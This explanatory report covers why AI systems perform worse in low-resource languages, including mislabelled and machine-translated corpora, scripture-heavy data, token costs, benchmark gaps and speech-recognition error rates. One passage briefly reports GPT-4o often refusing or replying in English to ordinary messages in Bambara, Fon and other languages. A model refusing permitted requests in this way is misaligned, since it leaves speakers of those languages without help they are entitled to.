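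A newer audit supports that inference for Yiddish. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the pages labeled as Yiddish in mC4. They looked for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic versions of the same site, and checked hundreds of sites and sample pages by hand. At least 29.8% of the pages were machine-translated, 21.9% were mislabeled Hebrew, and only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. Many of the machine-translated pages could have passed as correct under Kreutzer and colleagues' rules.

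Thompson and colleagues did not expect to find the same problem in languages that no translation system supported. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes translation for 1,600 languages, so that group is shrinking. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), a study of South Slavic web text, reports that a growing share of the web is automatically generated, although older crawls may contain worse translations because the software was worse.

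### Small Wikipedias

Developers rely on Wikipedia as a clean source for small languages. They train language identifiers on it and, as in FineWeb2, use it to decide what normal text looks like. An edition with few human editors can therefore affect how programs treat all other pages in that language.

Many such editions contain a lot of automated writing. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) compares articles on the same subjects across languages and checks how 889 of them were created. It flags an article if somebody used Wikipedia's translation tool to create it, or if accounts with names ending in "bot" wrote it or made most of the recent edits. It flagged 13.3% of the articles overall but 41.5% of those in Swahili (44 of 106). A flagged article may still be good, since a person may have corrected the translation carefully. But editions in languages much smaller than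 Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers, have fewer people to make corrections.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, relies on a volunteer Language Committee to judge proposals to open or close editions. In September 2025, the committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. Its decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, notes that Greenlandic has official status and about 60,000 speakers, but that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed to it in two decades. Most articles were very short or unintelligible. Some contained nonsense from early experimental translators, and later from tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator, who had academic training in Greenlandic, had to keep finding and deleting such text.

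The committee concluded that the edition could harm the language by misrepresenting it, and ordered the remaining articles moved to the Incubator, a site for trial editions. This stops the edition from growing, but it does not remove copies from earlier crawls or the corpora developers have built with them.

*“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a 404 Media report that Wikipedia editors elsewhere had restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding invented information in the translations. This kind of control requires editors who can read both languages and have time to compare the texts, and the Greenlandic edition had one person to do this.

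### Why religious text dominates

The Bible is often the longest text in a small language and the easiest to collect. Its publishers state which language it is in, and its numbered verses make it easy to match with translations in other languages. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 corpora, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

*ConLID* (2025) lists 1,254 languages for which the training data of GlotLID, a language identifier, consist only of Bible text. An identifier trained only on scripture in a language will recognise scripture most easily, so it may accept a sermon and reject planting advice. This makes it less likely to find the other writing that exists online in some of these languages. Developers may then train the next identifier on the religious pages it found. They also have trouble measuring the error, because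 the only test text available for many of these languages is also from the Bible.

A corpus of scripture has a narrow vocabulary. *Context Volume Drives Performance* (2026) measured this for Dhao, a language of eastern Indonesia. In New Testament passages that the researchers had set aside, 8.1% of the words did not appear in the rest of the New Testament, compared with 25.9% of the words in the Old Testament. Because the Old Testament is also scripture, the share is likely to be higher still in a clinic leaflet or a conversation about fertiliser.

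A small dictionary can supply some of the missing words. *Embedding Initialization for Unseen Low-resource Languages in Multilingual NMT* (2026) describes a translation system for Limbum, a language of Cameroon. The system was trained on 5,904 New Testament sentence pairs and 1,166 dictionary entries. Without the dictionary entries, its score on everyday dictionary items fell from 25.48 to 15.30, on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with a human translation. Its score on New Testament sentences hardly changed. The everyday test items came from the same dictionary as the training entries, so the benefit for ordinary conversation may be smaller.

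The Limbum result also shows why testing only on Bible text can be misleading. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025), a study of Guinea-Bissau Creole, discusses earlier work on Basque and Navajo in which adding dictionary data to Bible text brought no improvement. The earlier researchers had tested their systems only on other Bible passages, where everyday words would be of little help.

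### Checking by hand and choosing sources

Better filters can partly clean up a bad corpus, but they also delete good text. Caswell and colleagues used word lists and a more powerful language identifier to raise the median precision of their corpora from 5.5% to 71.2%. Kreutzer and colleagues tried a similar identifier on one of the collections they had audited. It raised the share of the Lingala corpus that was really in Lingala from 8% to 80%, but it also removed half of the genuine sentences. The corpus shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000, probably too few to train a useful model. Penedo and colleagues found that word lists were too strict for English-based pidgins, and kept some rejected pages if the web address mentioned the language or its country.

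Reading a sample takes relatively little time. Kreutzer and colleagues' volunteers needed between two minutes and two hours to check 100 lines. Even at two hours each, checking 100 lines from every corpus in FineWeb2 would take about 3,700 hours, or roughly two years of work for one person. It is harder to find people who can read each language. People who did not speak a language could often spot obvious rubbish, and in one collection they agreed with speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct. But they are unlikely to notice a fluent-looking machine translation or text in the wrong dialect.

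Ortiz Suarez and colleagues recruited more than 80 volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, and offered authorship of the paper to anyone who labelled at least 100 documents. For many languages they still found only one speaker, so nobody could check that person's labels. Some volunteers had little to label because the existing language identifiers had found few pages in their language.

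Developers can also start from sources they trust instead of cleaning a crawl. Katz and colleagues built a Yiddish corpus of 915 million words from nine sources, about three times the number of words that mC4 labels as Yiddish. They needed a research agreement with the Yiddish Book Center, permission from one of the publications, separate software to extract text from different sites, and a procedure to remove personal details from forum posts. Nearly four-fifths of the words came from the centre's 12,300 digitised books, a kind of collection that doesn't exist for languages that have rarely been printed.

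## How scarce text weakens language models

A multilingual model learns all its languages in one training run, so a language like Bambara competes for places in the vocabulary and for training time with languages that have thousands of times as much text. Transfer from those languages partly makes up for the shortage. On one widely used exam, the best models now score almost as well in Yoruba as in English, but most rural languages have no version of that exam.

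### How a vocabulary splits a sentence

Before training a model, developers fix its vocabulary, the list of pieces, called tokens, that it can split text into. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) explains how they build this list. A program starts with single letters, finds the two pieces that most often appear side by side in a large sample of text, and adds the joined pair to the list. It repeats this step until the list is full, at about 200,000 entries for OpenAI's GPT-6.1. Frequent words become single tokens, but the list fills up before the program has joined all the parts of rarer words. For example, "meeting" is one token in GPT-6.1, while the Swedish *mötet* is two, *mö* and *tet*.

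That example is a little unfair, because *mötet* means "the meeting", which normally takes two tokens in English as well. Whole sentences give a better comparison. Silfverström sent the same 3,000 sentences through twelve recent models and compared the tokens each provider billed. Swedish needed between 32% and 68% more tokens than English, and Finnish up to twice as many. Both are national languages of rich countries, so some extra cost is normal for any language other than English.

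*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured 19 African languages using about 2,000 professionally translated sentences. The table gives some results for GPT-5. The last column shows how many words fit into 128,000 tokens.

| Language | Script | Tokens per word | Multiple of English | Words in 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.22 | 1.00 | 105,108 |
| Hausa | Latin | 1.64 | 1.35 | 77,821 |
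| Swahili | Latin | 1.87 | 1.54 | 68,386 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2.26 | 1.85 | 56,680 |
| Bambara | Latin | 2.41 | 1.98 | 53,033 |
| Zulu | Latin | 2.75 | 2.26 | 46,565 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 14,272 |
| Bambara | N'Ko | 10.86 | 8.92 | 11,781 |

Somide describes the multiple as the number of times more tokens a speaker pays for "the same meaning", but it compares tokens per word, and the amount of meaning in a word varies between languages. The English sentence "the rain came early so we planted the maize today" has ten words and takes about 12 tokens at the average English rate. A Swahili version, *mvua ilikuja mapema kwa hivyo tulipanda mahindi leo*, has eight words, because Swahili has no word for "the" and expresses "we planted" in the single word *tulipanda*. At the average Swahili rate, it takes about 15 tokens. The Swahili version therefore takes roughly 23% more tokens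 than the English, rather than the 54% in the table. The same correction applies to Zulu, which also builds long words.

A language's script affects how many tokens a word needs much more than the word's length does. Bambara written in Latin letters needs about twice as many tokens per word as English. In the N'Ko script, it needs nearly nine times as many. When a model's vocabulary barely covers a script, the model has to split letters into bytes, the units in which computers store text. An Amharic letter takes up three bytes, so a three-letter word can need up to nine tokens.

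IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a study of 200 languages in which one model needed up to 17 times as many tokens for one language as for another. Asturian, a language of northern Spain with few speakers, needed relatively few tokens. It shares the Latin alphabet and many word parts with larger Romance languages such as Italian, so the vocabulary already contained useful pieces from those languages' text.

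### What the extra tokens cost

Most providers charge by the token. Somide estimated that, at June 2026 prices, an assistant answering a million queries a month with GPT-5 would cost $182,669 a year in English, $338,743 in Yoruba and $1,345,279 in Amharic. These estimates assume 1,000 words per query in every language, so they probably overstate the bill for languages with long words.

Switching to a different model can save far more than the amount of that error. With Gemma 4, an open model from Google, Amharic needs only 2.47 times as many tokens per word as English. The Amharic words are the same length for both models, so most of GPT-5's sevenfold difference must come from its vocabulary. Gemma is also cheaper per token, and Somide's estimate for the Amharic assistant falls to $49,500, well below the price of the English one on GPT-5. But Gemma doesn't lower the multiple for N'Ko, which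 is still 8.73, and its multiples for Hausa and Yoruba are slightly higher than GPT-5's. An organisation that serves several languages may find that no single vocabulary suits them all.

Extra tokens also take longer to generate and fill up the context window, the amount of text that a model can process at once. A farm advice service might load crop guides, weather forecasts and market prices into the window along with each question. An Indian investor quoted by IT之家 gave the example of a tutor needing to remember a pupil's earlier mistakes. If the pupil's language fills the window quickly, the oldest lessons drop out first. Larger windows in newer models ease the problem, but an Amharic speaker can still fit only a fraction as much text in them as an English speaker.

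Models may also handle long texts less accurately in smaller languages. UNU's *How Far Can AI Read?* describes ONERULER, a test in which models had to find facts hidden in long passages in 26 languages. The gap in accuracy between the five languages with the most Wikipedia articles and the five with the fewest grew from 11% at 8,000 tokens to 34% at 128,000. The models, which included Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini, are now several generations old. The amount of text available in a language did not fully determine its rank, since Polish came first on the longer passages, English sixth and Chinese fourth from last.

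It is less clear whether splitting words into more pieces makes a model worse at shorter tasks. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models in 16 African languages and found lower exam scores in the languages with more tokens per word. But a language with little text usually gets both a poor vocabulary and little training, and either could lower the score. The paper also estimates that doubling the number of tokens would quadruple the cost of training. That estimate is too high for most training runs. Only one part of the calculation grows with the square of the text's length, and developers usually cut training text into pieces of a fixed length, so doubling the tokens roughly doubles the cost.

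Arnett (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, found that enlarging the vocabulary does not by itself reduce the differences between languages. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language did reduce them, as did allowing a single token to span the space between two words. Both changes have to be made before training. Users can't alter a finished model's vocabulary, so they can only choose another model.

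### How much training each language gets

Developers also decide how often to draw on each language during training. If they simply used all the text they had, English would take up most of the run and Bambara almost none of it. A common way to even out the shares is

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j n_j^{\,a}}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of training that goes to language *i*, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of text in that language, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. The sum in the denominator runs over all the languages and makes the shares add up to 100%. With *a* = 1, each language gets training in proportion to its text. With *a* = 0, every language gets the same amount.

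Suppose a model is trained on only two languages, one with a trillion tokens and one with a billion. At *a* = 1, the larger language gets 1,000 times as much training as the smaller one, whose share is about 0.1% of the total. At *a* = 0.3, the larger language gets only about eight times as much (1,000<sup>0.3</sup>), and the smaller one's share rises to about 11%.

The formula cannot create new text. If the run lasts a trillion tokens, the smaller language's share of about 11% is roughly 112 billion tokens, but that language has only one billion, so the model will train on each text in it about 112 times. Repetition helps at first, since a model doesn't learn everything from a text in one pass, but each further pass adds less, and the model may start to memorise passages instead of learning how the language works. About 11% of the text in the larger language goes unused.

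Repetition also multiplies the flaws in a corpus. If most of the text in a language comes from the New Testament, the model trains on the same parables again and again, while the text still contains few words for fertiliser or fever. If only 1% of a corpus is usable, as in the NLLB sample for Lombard, sampling that corpus more often mainly adds noise and text in other languages. A low value of *a* therefore makes sense only for corpora that somebody has checked.

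Balancing languages gets harder as their number grows. If the model had a hundred languages with a billion tokens each instead of one, each would get about 0.9% of training at *a* = 0.3, and the trillion-token language would get only about 7%. That would probably weaken the model in its largest language, from which the others gain much of their ability. Developers may therefore choose a higher *a*, limit repetitions or leave some languages out. They can also use the formula to sample text for building the vocabulary, which gives smaller languages more entries but leaves fewer for the large ones.

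### What carries over between languages

A multilingual model uses the same parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for all its languages, so training on one language can improve its predictions in another. The benefit is most direct when the languages share words and spellings, but facts and skills can also transfer. A model that has learned from English text that maize needs nitrogen can often answer a question about this in Swahili, if its training text included enough Swahili for it to recognise the words for maize and nitrogen.

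How well language models handle a language may depend more on whether it has close relatives than on how many people speak it. *PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on mathematics in 18 languages that earlier benchmarks had mostly left out. The models did worst in Chuvash, which has about a million native speakers in Russia, and Amharic, which has 32 million. They did better in Upper and Lower Sorbian, Slavic languages of eastern Germany with about 13,000 and 7,000 native speakers. Sorbian resembles Czech and Polish and uses the Latin alphabet, while Chuvash is the only surviving language in its branch of the Turkic family and Amharic has a script that few other languages use. This evidence is only suggestive, because the languages differ in other ways too.

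Transfer is more useful for reading a language than for writing it. *AFRICAN LANGUAGES AI SAFETY READINESS REPORT* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives results for seven kinds of task in 14 African languages. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 recognised the topic of a text 84.8% of the time in the African languages and 89.7% in English. It scored 67.5% in the African languages and 88.5% in English on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 59.9% and 82.4% on mathematics. A few familiar words may be enough to tell that a text is about sport, but a single ending or a small word such as "each" can change the answer to an arithmetic problem.

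Translation into the African languages was weaker still. GPT-4.1 scored 47.3 on a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, compared with 73.1 for English, though the measure is not strictly comparable between languages. A model writing a sentence must choose every word and ending, and it risks a mistake if it replaces a missing word with one from a related language. When Hämmerl and colleagues used translation software to draft their mathematics problems, native speakers found technical terms from neighbouring languages in the drafts. For some languages, including Catalan and Sorbian, software built for a single pair of languages produced better drafts than large commercial systems.

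Even so, transfer has produced good writing in some languages with little text. TechRadar's *'A transformative moment'* reports that a version of Google's Gemini Pro scored above 4.5 out of 5 for text it wrote in Kinyarwanda, which has about 12 million speakers. The study came from TrainAI, a division of the translation company RWS, and its head of innovation credited much of the result to cross-lingual transfer. But Kinyarwanda is a national language that schools and government use. The study also found that a new version of GPT did worse than smaller models on several writing tasks where its predecessor had been competitive. An organisation that depends on a model for one small language would therefore need to test every new version.

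### How the newest models score

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives the most recent figures. It lists the scores of four models that were current in November 2026 in 15 languages, each as a percentage of the same model's score in English. The scores come from Global-MMLU, which extends a large English multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects to 42 languages.

| Claude model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
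|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

A figure of 98.5% would mean that a model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly in English answered 88 or 89 correctly in Yoruba. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest general model, the gap between the two languages has almost disappeared on this exam. Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the total for any one score. That is about as large as Fable's gap in Yoruba, so the gap's approximate size matters more than the exact figure.

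Haiku 5.5, the smallest and cheapest of the four, scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, a gap nearly nine times as large as Fable's. A rural health or farming service with a small budget is more likely to use a model like Haiku. Anthropic ran the model at the highest effort setting, which makes it produce far more tokens before it answers, and such a service is unlikely to do the same. The differences between languages may be larger at ordinary settings, but Anthropic gives no figures for those.

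Yoruba has the lowest score for all four models, but it is far from the least-resourced language. It has tens of millions of speakers, newspapers, university courses and a larger Wikipedia than most African languages have. Fable's result therefore shows that a model can do very well with a modest amount of text, but not how it would do with the few thousand pages, mostly scripture, that many smaller languages have.

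The best models have clearly improved a great deal since early 2025. In the results that Azime and colleagues collected, GPT-4.1 scored 71.4% in English on a similar exam and averaged 60.2% in the 14 African languages, or about 84% of its English score. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the African-language average was about 72% of the English score. The comparison with these older models is rough because the languages and questions were not the same as Anthropic's.

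### Mathematics in 18 smaller languages

*PLURAMATH*, from July 2026, tested models from more companies on harder questions. Hämmerl and colleagues took 500 problems from an existing benchmark, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions, and had them translated into languages from Hindi and Polish to Tatar and Lower Sorbian. Native speakers with degrees in computer science or mathematics checked every problem. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and many open models, from ones small enough to run on a laptop to some of the largest available.

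Each of the four difficulty levels had twice the weight of the one below it, so the olympiad level made up 8/15 of the total. The models' weighted scores averaged 2.15 points lower in the 18 languages than in four high-resource ones. The gap was 0.67 points for Greek and Polish and 4.86 for Chuvash and Amharic. The models generally scored higher in languages that belong to a higher class on Joshi and colleagues' scale (a rank correlation of 0.65). Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 varied much less from language to language than those for the small models.

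Scores were low in every language, including English, so a gap of two points can be a substantial part of the total. One reason for the low scores was that each answer, including the reasoning, was limited to 2,000 tokens, and many models reached the limit before they found a solution. The limit may also have widened the gap, because the same chain of reasoning takes more tokens in Amharic or Odia than in English. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often needed far fewer tokens for a correct answer, which may partly explain why they were more consistent across languages.

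Hämmerl and colleagues tried two ways around the language barrier. One was to give the model the problem in the original language but tell it to reason in English. The other was to use an older translation system to translate the problem back into English or another large language. Neither helped most models much. The translation result suggests that poor reading was not the only difficulty, but the translation system may have introduced errors of its own, especially in languages where it is weak.

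They found a closer link with the ability to follow instructions. A program marked an answer as correct only if the model had put it in a special box, so models that didn't do this lost points even when their mathematics was right. Speakers of the languages read a sample of the reasoning and found that the models often switched to English, wrote clumsy or incoherent sentences, or stopped before the end. Part of the measured gap therefore reflects form and unfinished work, but a farmer or a pupil could not use such an answer.

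The language of the instructions mattered much more in ONERULER, the older test of long passages that UNU describes. With Korean passages of 128,000 tokens, English instructions raised accuracy from 61% to 77%. Writing instructions in English is therefore worth trying with long documents, even though it helped little with mathematics.

### African languages in older tests

AfroBench, the broadest benchmark for African languages, has 22 datasets covering 64 languages and 15 kinds of task. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) reports that models did better in languages with more text online, and that small models built for one task sometimes beat large general ones. Shikwambane wrote it for Lelapa AI, a South African company that helped create AfroBench. Lelapa has an interest in the second finding because it sells small models of that kind,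 but detailed results from a shorter version of the benchmark support the first.

Azime and colleagues use that shorter version in their October 2026 report. They tested or collected results for much older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 and Llama 4. On three tasks that involve reading or recognising a language, the best of three models averaged 77.5% in African languages and 93.1% in western, northern and southern European languages. Across 14 African languages, GPT-4o's accuracy relative to English also tended to be higher for languages with more text in FineWeb2. The rank correlation was 0.85 for recognising topics and 0.64 for translation, though 14 languages are too few for a precise estimate.

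In another test, the researchers wrote to GPT-4o in different languages and checked whether it replied in the same one. It usually did in Swahili, but in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo, Bambara and several others, it often refused or answered in English. Someone who reads only Bambara can't use an English reply, even an accurate one. A language identification program judged the replies, and such programs make more mistakes in smaller languages, so some replies in the right language may have been counted as failures. Newer models may also do better.

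Some of the scores in the report are too odd to be measures of language ability. Llama 4 got 11.2% on the English exam, where choosing at random among four answers would give 25%, and did better in the African languages, with 15.8%. Yet it solved 97.6% of the English mathematics problems, so it probably gave its exam answers in a form that the marking program could not read. The same problem could lower a score in any language, and it is harder to notice in one that the researchers don't speak.

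### What translated exams leave out

Nearly all these results come from translated exams. Translation gives every language the same questions, so a difference in scores can't come from easier content. But the translators use standard spelling and a careful style. Someone typing a question about a sick goat may spell words as they sound, use a local dialect and switch languages halfway through. A model that does well on the exam can still misread that message.

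In a multiple-choice exam, the model also writes almost nothing in the language and only has to understand enough to pick a letter. Hämmerl and colleagues cite a study of 65,000 pieces of reasoning that models produced for questions from Global-MMLU, the same exam for which Anthropic reports results. The reasoning failed to support the answer at least twice as often in non-Latin scripts as in Latin ones. In low-resource languages, models often reached the right answer through an incoherent explanation. The explanation may matter more than the answer to a nurse who wants to know why a medicine is unsafe in pregnancy.

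Tests of grammar point to the same weakness. Linguists designed Burkert and colleagues' benchmark *M-GATE*, which covers 30 languages. TrainAI's August press release announcing the benchmark, *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026), reports that leading models did worse than chance in some of them. TrainAI sells language data and testing, so it benefits from such results. But multiple-choice exams about history or medicine don't test grammar, so a model could score close to its English level on them and still get many word endings wrong on a grammar test. The M-GATE result is hard to reconcile with the excellent marks for Kinyarwanda in TrainAI's other study, unless results depend heavily on the language and the way of testing.

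Memorised answers can also inflate scores. Many exam questions have been on the web in English for years, and models may have trained on them along with the answers. A model that recognises a translated question could repeat the answer without working it out. Hämmerl and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own problems, some of which come from well-known textbooks and competitions. The memorised version is most likely to be in English, so a good Yoruba score obtained this way would show that the model can match a Yoruba question with an English one, a useful skill but a narrower one than reasoning in Yoruba.

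Test errors can also lower a language's scores. Azime and colleagues attribute some of the low translation scores for Yoruba to known mistakes in FLORES, the collection of translated sentences behind many of these tests. A model that writes correct Yoruba loses points if the reference translation is wrong. Finally, a written exam doesn't measure how well a system understands speech, and an exam written for American students tests little knowledge of local crops, clinics or laws.

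### Languages with no test

FLORES, a standard test, includes 57 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Azime and colleagues rank these by their readiness for tests of AI safety, along with Nigerian Pidgin, which they added because it has many speakers and gains so much from English. They call 15 of the 58 fully ready, 10 mostly ready and 33 emerging. They put all the others in the lowest category, "foundational support needed", for lack of evidence, since languages without a standard test can't be compared.

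There are still good reasons to expect worse results in most untested languages. Researchers choose languages that have available translators, an agreed spelling and some text, all of which also help a model. Once a test exists, developers can see where their model fails and collect data to improve it. The languages in Global-MMLU and FLORES are therefore a poor sample of the rest, and averages over their 42 or 200 languages will probably look better than an average over all 7,000.

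Models will do better in a few untested languages than this suggests. A variety that closely resembles a large language and shares its spelling may benefit from transfer almost as much as Nigerian Pidgin does. But a model may also answer in the larger language, and a program that checks the reply may miss the error because the two are so similar.

Testing a model in a language takes much less work than building a training corpus for that language. Most of the languages in *PLURAMATH* needed only one or two main checkers, who had two to four weeks to review the 500 translated problems. Corrections ranged from fewer than 10 problems in Hindi and Odia to all 500 in Kazakh and Uzbek. The checkers were volunteers, and most became co-authors. But many rural languages have no translation software to produce a first draft, so people would have to translate every question from scratch. They would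 also need questions that suit how the language is used. Upper and Lower Sorbian, for example, are not used to teach university mathematics, and their speakers would learn less from a test of olympiad problems than from a test of letters, local news or medical leaflets.

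## How scarce recordings weaken speech recognition, and how much speech is enough

When someone asks a phone a question aloud, a speech recogniser transcribes it and a language model answers the transcript. A model that does well on a written exam in Yoruba can still fail to help a farmer if the recogniser writes "maze" instead of "maize". Several experiments since 2025 have measured how much recognition improves with more hours of recorded speech.

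### Learning sounds, then spellings

Most current recognisers learn in two stages. The first, pretraining, needs only audio. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, describe it for a family of recognisers that Meta released in November 2025. A program slices each recording into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, and the model turns every window into a list of numbers. The training procedure then hides parts of the recording. For each hidden window, the model has to pick the real sound from a set that also contains 100 other hidden windows from the same recording. Its penalty is

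$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c,q))}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c,\tilde{q}))}$$

where *c* is the model's description of the gap, based on the sound around it, *q* is a code for the window that was really there, and *sim* measures how alike two lists of numbers are. The sum runs over all 101 candidates. The penalty shrinks as *c* comes to resemble the true window more than the false ones, so the model gradually learns which sounds go together in speech. Meta used 4.3 million hours of audio in more than 1,600 languages.

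The second stage, fine-tuning, uses transcripts to connect the sounds with letters. Keren and colleagues built two kinds of recogniser. One outputs a letter, or a blank, for each window of sound. The other adds a decoder that, like a language model, writes the transcript one character at a time, taking into account what it has already written. The decoder usually makes fewer mistakes, because it also learns which letters and words tend to follow each other. But it is slower and can get stuck repeating itself. The simpler kind can't repeat itself for long, because it outputs at most one letter per window.

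### What goes wrong in an unfamiliar language

Keren and colleagues trained one test version of the model without German, then tested it on a recording of the phrase *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next"). It produced "vas komt als nekstes". The model recognized the sounds but spelled them as they might be spelled in another language. A German reader could still understand the result, but three of the four words are misspelled, so the word error rate is 75%.

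If a recogniser chooses the wrong script, nearly every letter is wrong. Some languages, such as Urdu, have more than one script. A recogniser can also mistake a language for a close relative and write in that language instead. Telling Meta's model which language and script to expect lowered its character error rate (the equivalent of word error rate for letters) from 11.8% to 7.9% on one set of volunteer recordings. A phone service can give the model this information only if it knows which language the caller will speak.

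Recognisers with a decoder can also invent text. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on recordings of people describing pictures in 19 African languages, and had native speakers check some of the output. The speakers found runaway repetition in 14 of the languages. One model correctly transcribed the opening of a clip in Soga, a language of Uganda, and then wrote "emiti" more than 100 times. Such loops affected at most 1.2% of clips, but a single one can add a hundred errors. Olufemi and colleagues also trained a version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open recogniser, on Luganda, but it still produced long stretches of English for 124 of 638 Luganda clips.

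With no training in a language, Whisper can do far worse. Vaani, the Indian recording project, reports in a case study that fine-tuning a small Whisper model on Garo, a language of north-eastern India, cut its word error rate by 97.5%, to 9.74%. The original rate must have been about 390%, which means the model added roughly three words for every word spoken.

### Meta's recogniser for 1,600 languages

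More than 500 of the languages in Omnilingual ASR had never had a recogniser. Keren and colleagues report 120,710 hours of transcribed training speech in total, but the parts they list add up to about 177,700. The table shows how the largest model performed.

| Transcribed speech in training | Languages | Average character error rate | Languages below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 (95%) |
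| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | Under 5% | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |

Keren and colleagues at Meta use a character error rate of 10% as a rough mark of quality, but one wrong letter makes a whole word count as wrong. When Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned an Omnilingual model, its character error rate was 17% of its word error rate in Shona, 25% in Luganda and 41% in Amharic. At those ratios, a model that just met Meta's mark would have a word error rate of about 60% in Shona, 40% in Luganda and 24% in Amharic.

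The test recordings were also easier to transcribe than ordinary speech. For most languages, they come from an earlier Meta collection, mainly of religious texts read clearly by a few speakers. In one comparison, a version of the model had a character error rate of 2.5% on that collection and 13.4% on newly commissioned spontaneous speech. Many languages in the bottom row probably have only the newer, harder recordings, since Meta commissioned about ten hours for each language. The jump from under 5% to 18% may therefore reflect the kind of speech as well as the number of hours.

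For languages outside the 1,600, Meta offers a version that learns from a few examples. In training, it receives several recordings with their transcripts and must then transcribe a new recording in the same language, so it learns to use the examples as a guide to spelling. A speaker of an unsupported language can then supply ten short recordings with transcripts, without training the model further. On 32 languages that Meta held back from training, ten examples gave an average character error rate of 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples. In a separate test, choosing examples similar in meaning to the new recording cut errors by up to another 11%. But half of the 32 were high-resource languages such as German, which have close relatives in the training data, so an isolated rural language might gain less.

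### Independent tests on spontaneous speech

Olufemi and colleagues tested Meta's largest model on their picture descriptions in 19 languages, all of which Meta had included in the model's training. Its word error rate averaged 52.3%. They also tested seven of the languages with the version that learns from ten examples, and fine-tuned a much smaller Omnilingual model on each language's own recordings.

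| Language | Largest model, as released | With ten examples | Smaller model, trained on the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 21.8% | 26.9% | 11.7% |
| Lingala | 35.3% | 36.0% | 29.7% |
| Ewe | 49.5% | 53.7% | 28.7% |
| Fula | 52.7% | 51.2% | 38.6% |
| Acholi | 60.7% | 46.4% | 33.0% |
| Tigrinya | 61.3% | 64.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolaytta | 85.2% | 72.4% | 35.8% |

Ten examples lowered the error rate a good deal in Acholi and Wolaytta but raised it slightly in four of the other five languages. Training on the language itself, with between 25 and 190 hours of speech for each, worked better than using ten examples in all seven, by an average of 19.4 points.

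Recordings in other languages did not make up for a lack of recordings in the target language. When Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 18 of the languages and tested it on the nineteenth, it did 6 to 47 points worse than before the fine-tuning, which had apparently erased some of what the model had learned about the missing language. However, a single model trained on all 19 languages came within about one point of 19 separate models, so a small organisation could maintain one model instead of many.

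Results on broader collections look better. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 open recognisers on six public collections in 39 African languages. Omnilingual models ranked highest, and the best two had median word error rates of 32% to 34%. These collections include read speech, which probably explains much of the difference from the 52.3% above. The best models were also among the slowest, and they ran on a data-centre chip. On a single thread of an ordinary processor, Olufemi and colleagues' most accurate model took four to five times a clip's length to transcribe it and needed 10.5 gigabytes of memory. A simpler model without the decoder ran about four times faster than real time but was 3.5 points less accurate.

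Some commercial systems do well in large languages. In *Monsoon*, Banga, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested five systems in September 2026 on spontaneous speech in Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, each of which has tens of millions of speakers. Average error rates were 11.8% for Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2, 14.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17.4% for ElevenLabs Scribe v2, 25.9% for Muse Voice Transcribe and 49.0% for GPT Realtime Whisper. These are "semantic" error rates, which use a language model to exclude differences that don't change the content, so they are lower than ordinary word error rates would be. Banga and colleagues also had recordings in Kashmiri, which none of the five systems supported.

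Speech recognisers can do well on older, standard tests and still do poorly on new recordings. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) found this when it tested leading recognisers on recent YouTube recordings, including speech from seven Arabic-speaking countries.

### Why rural callers are harder to understand

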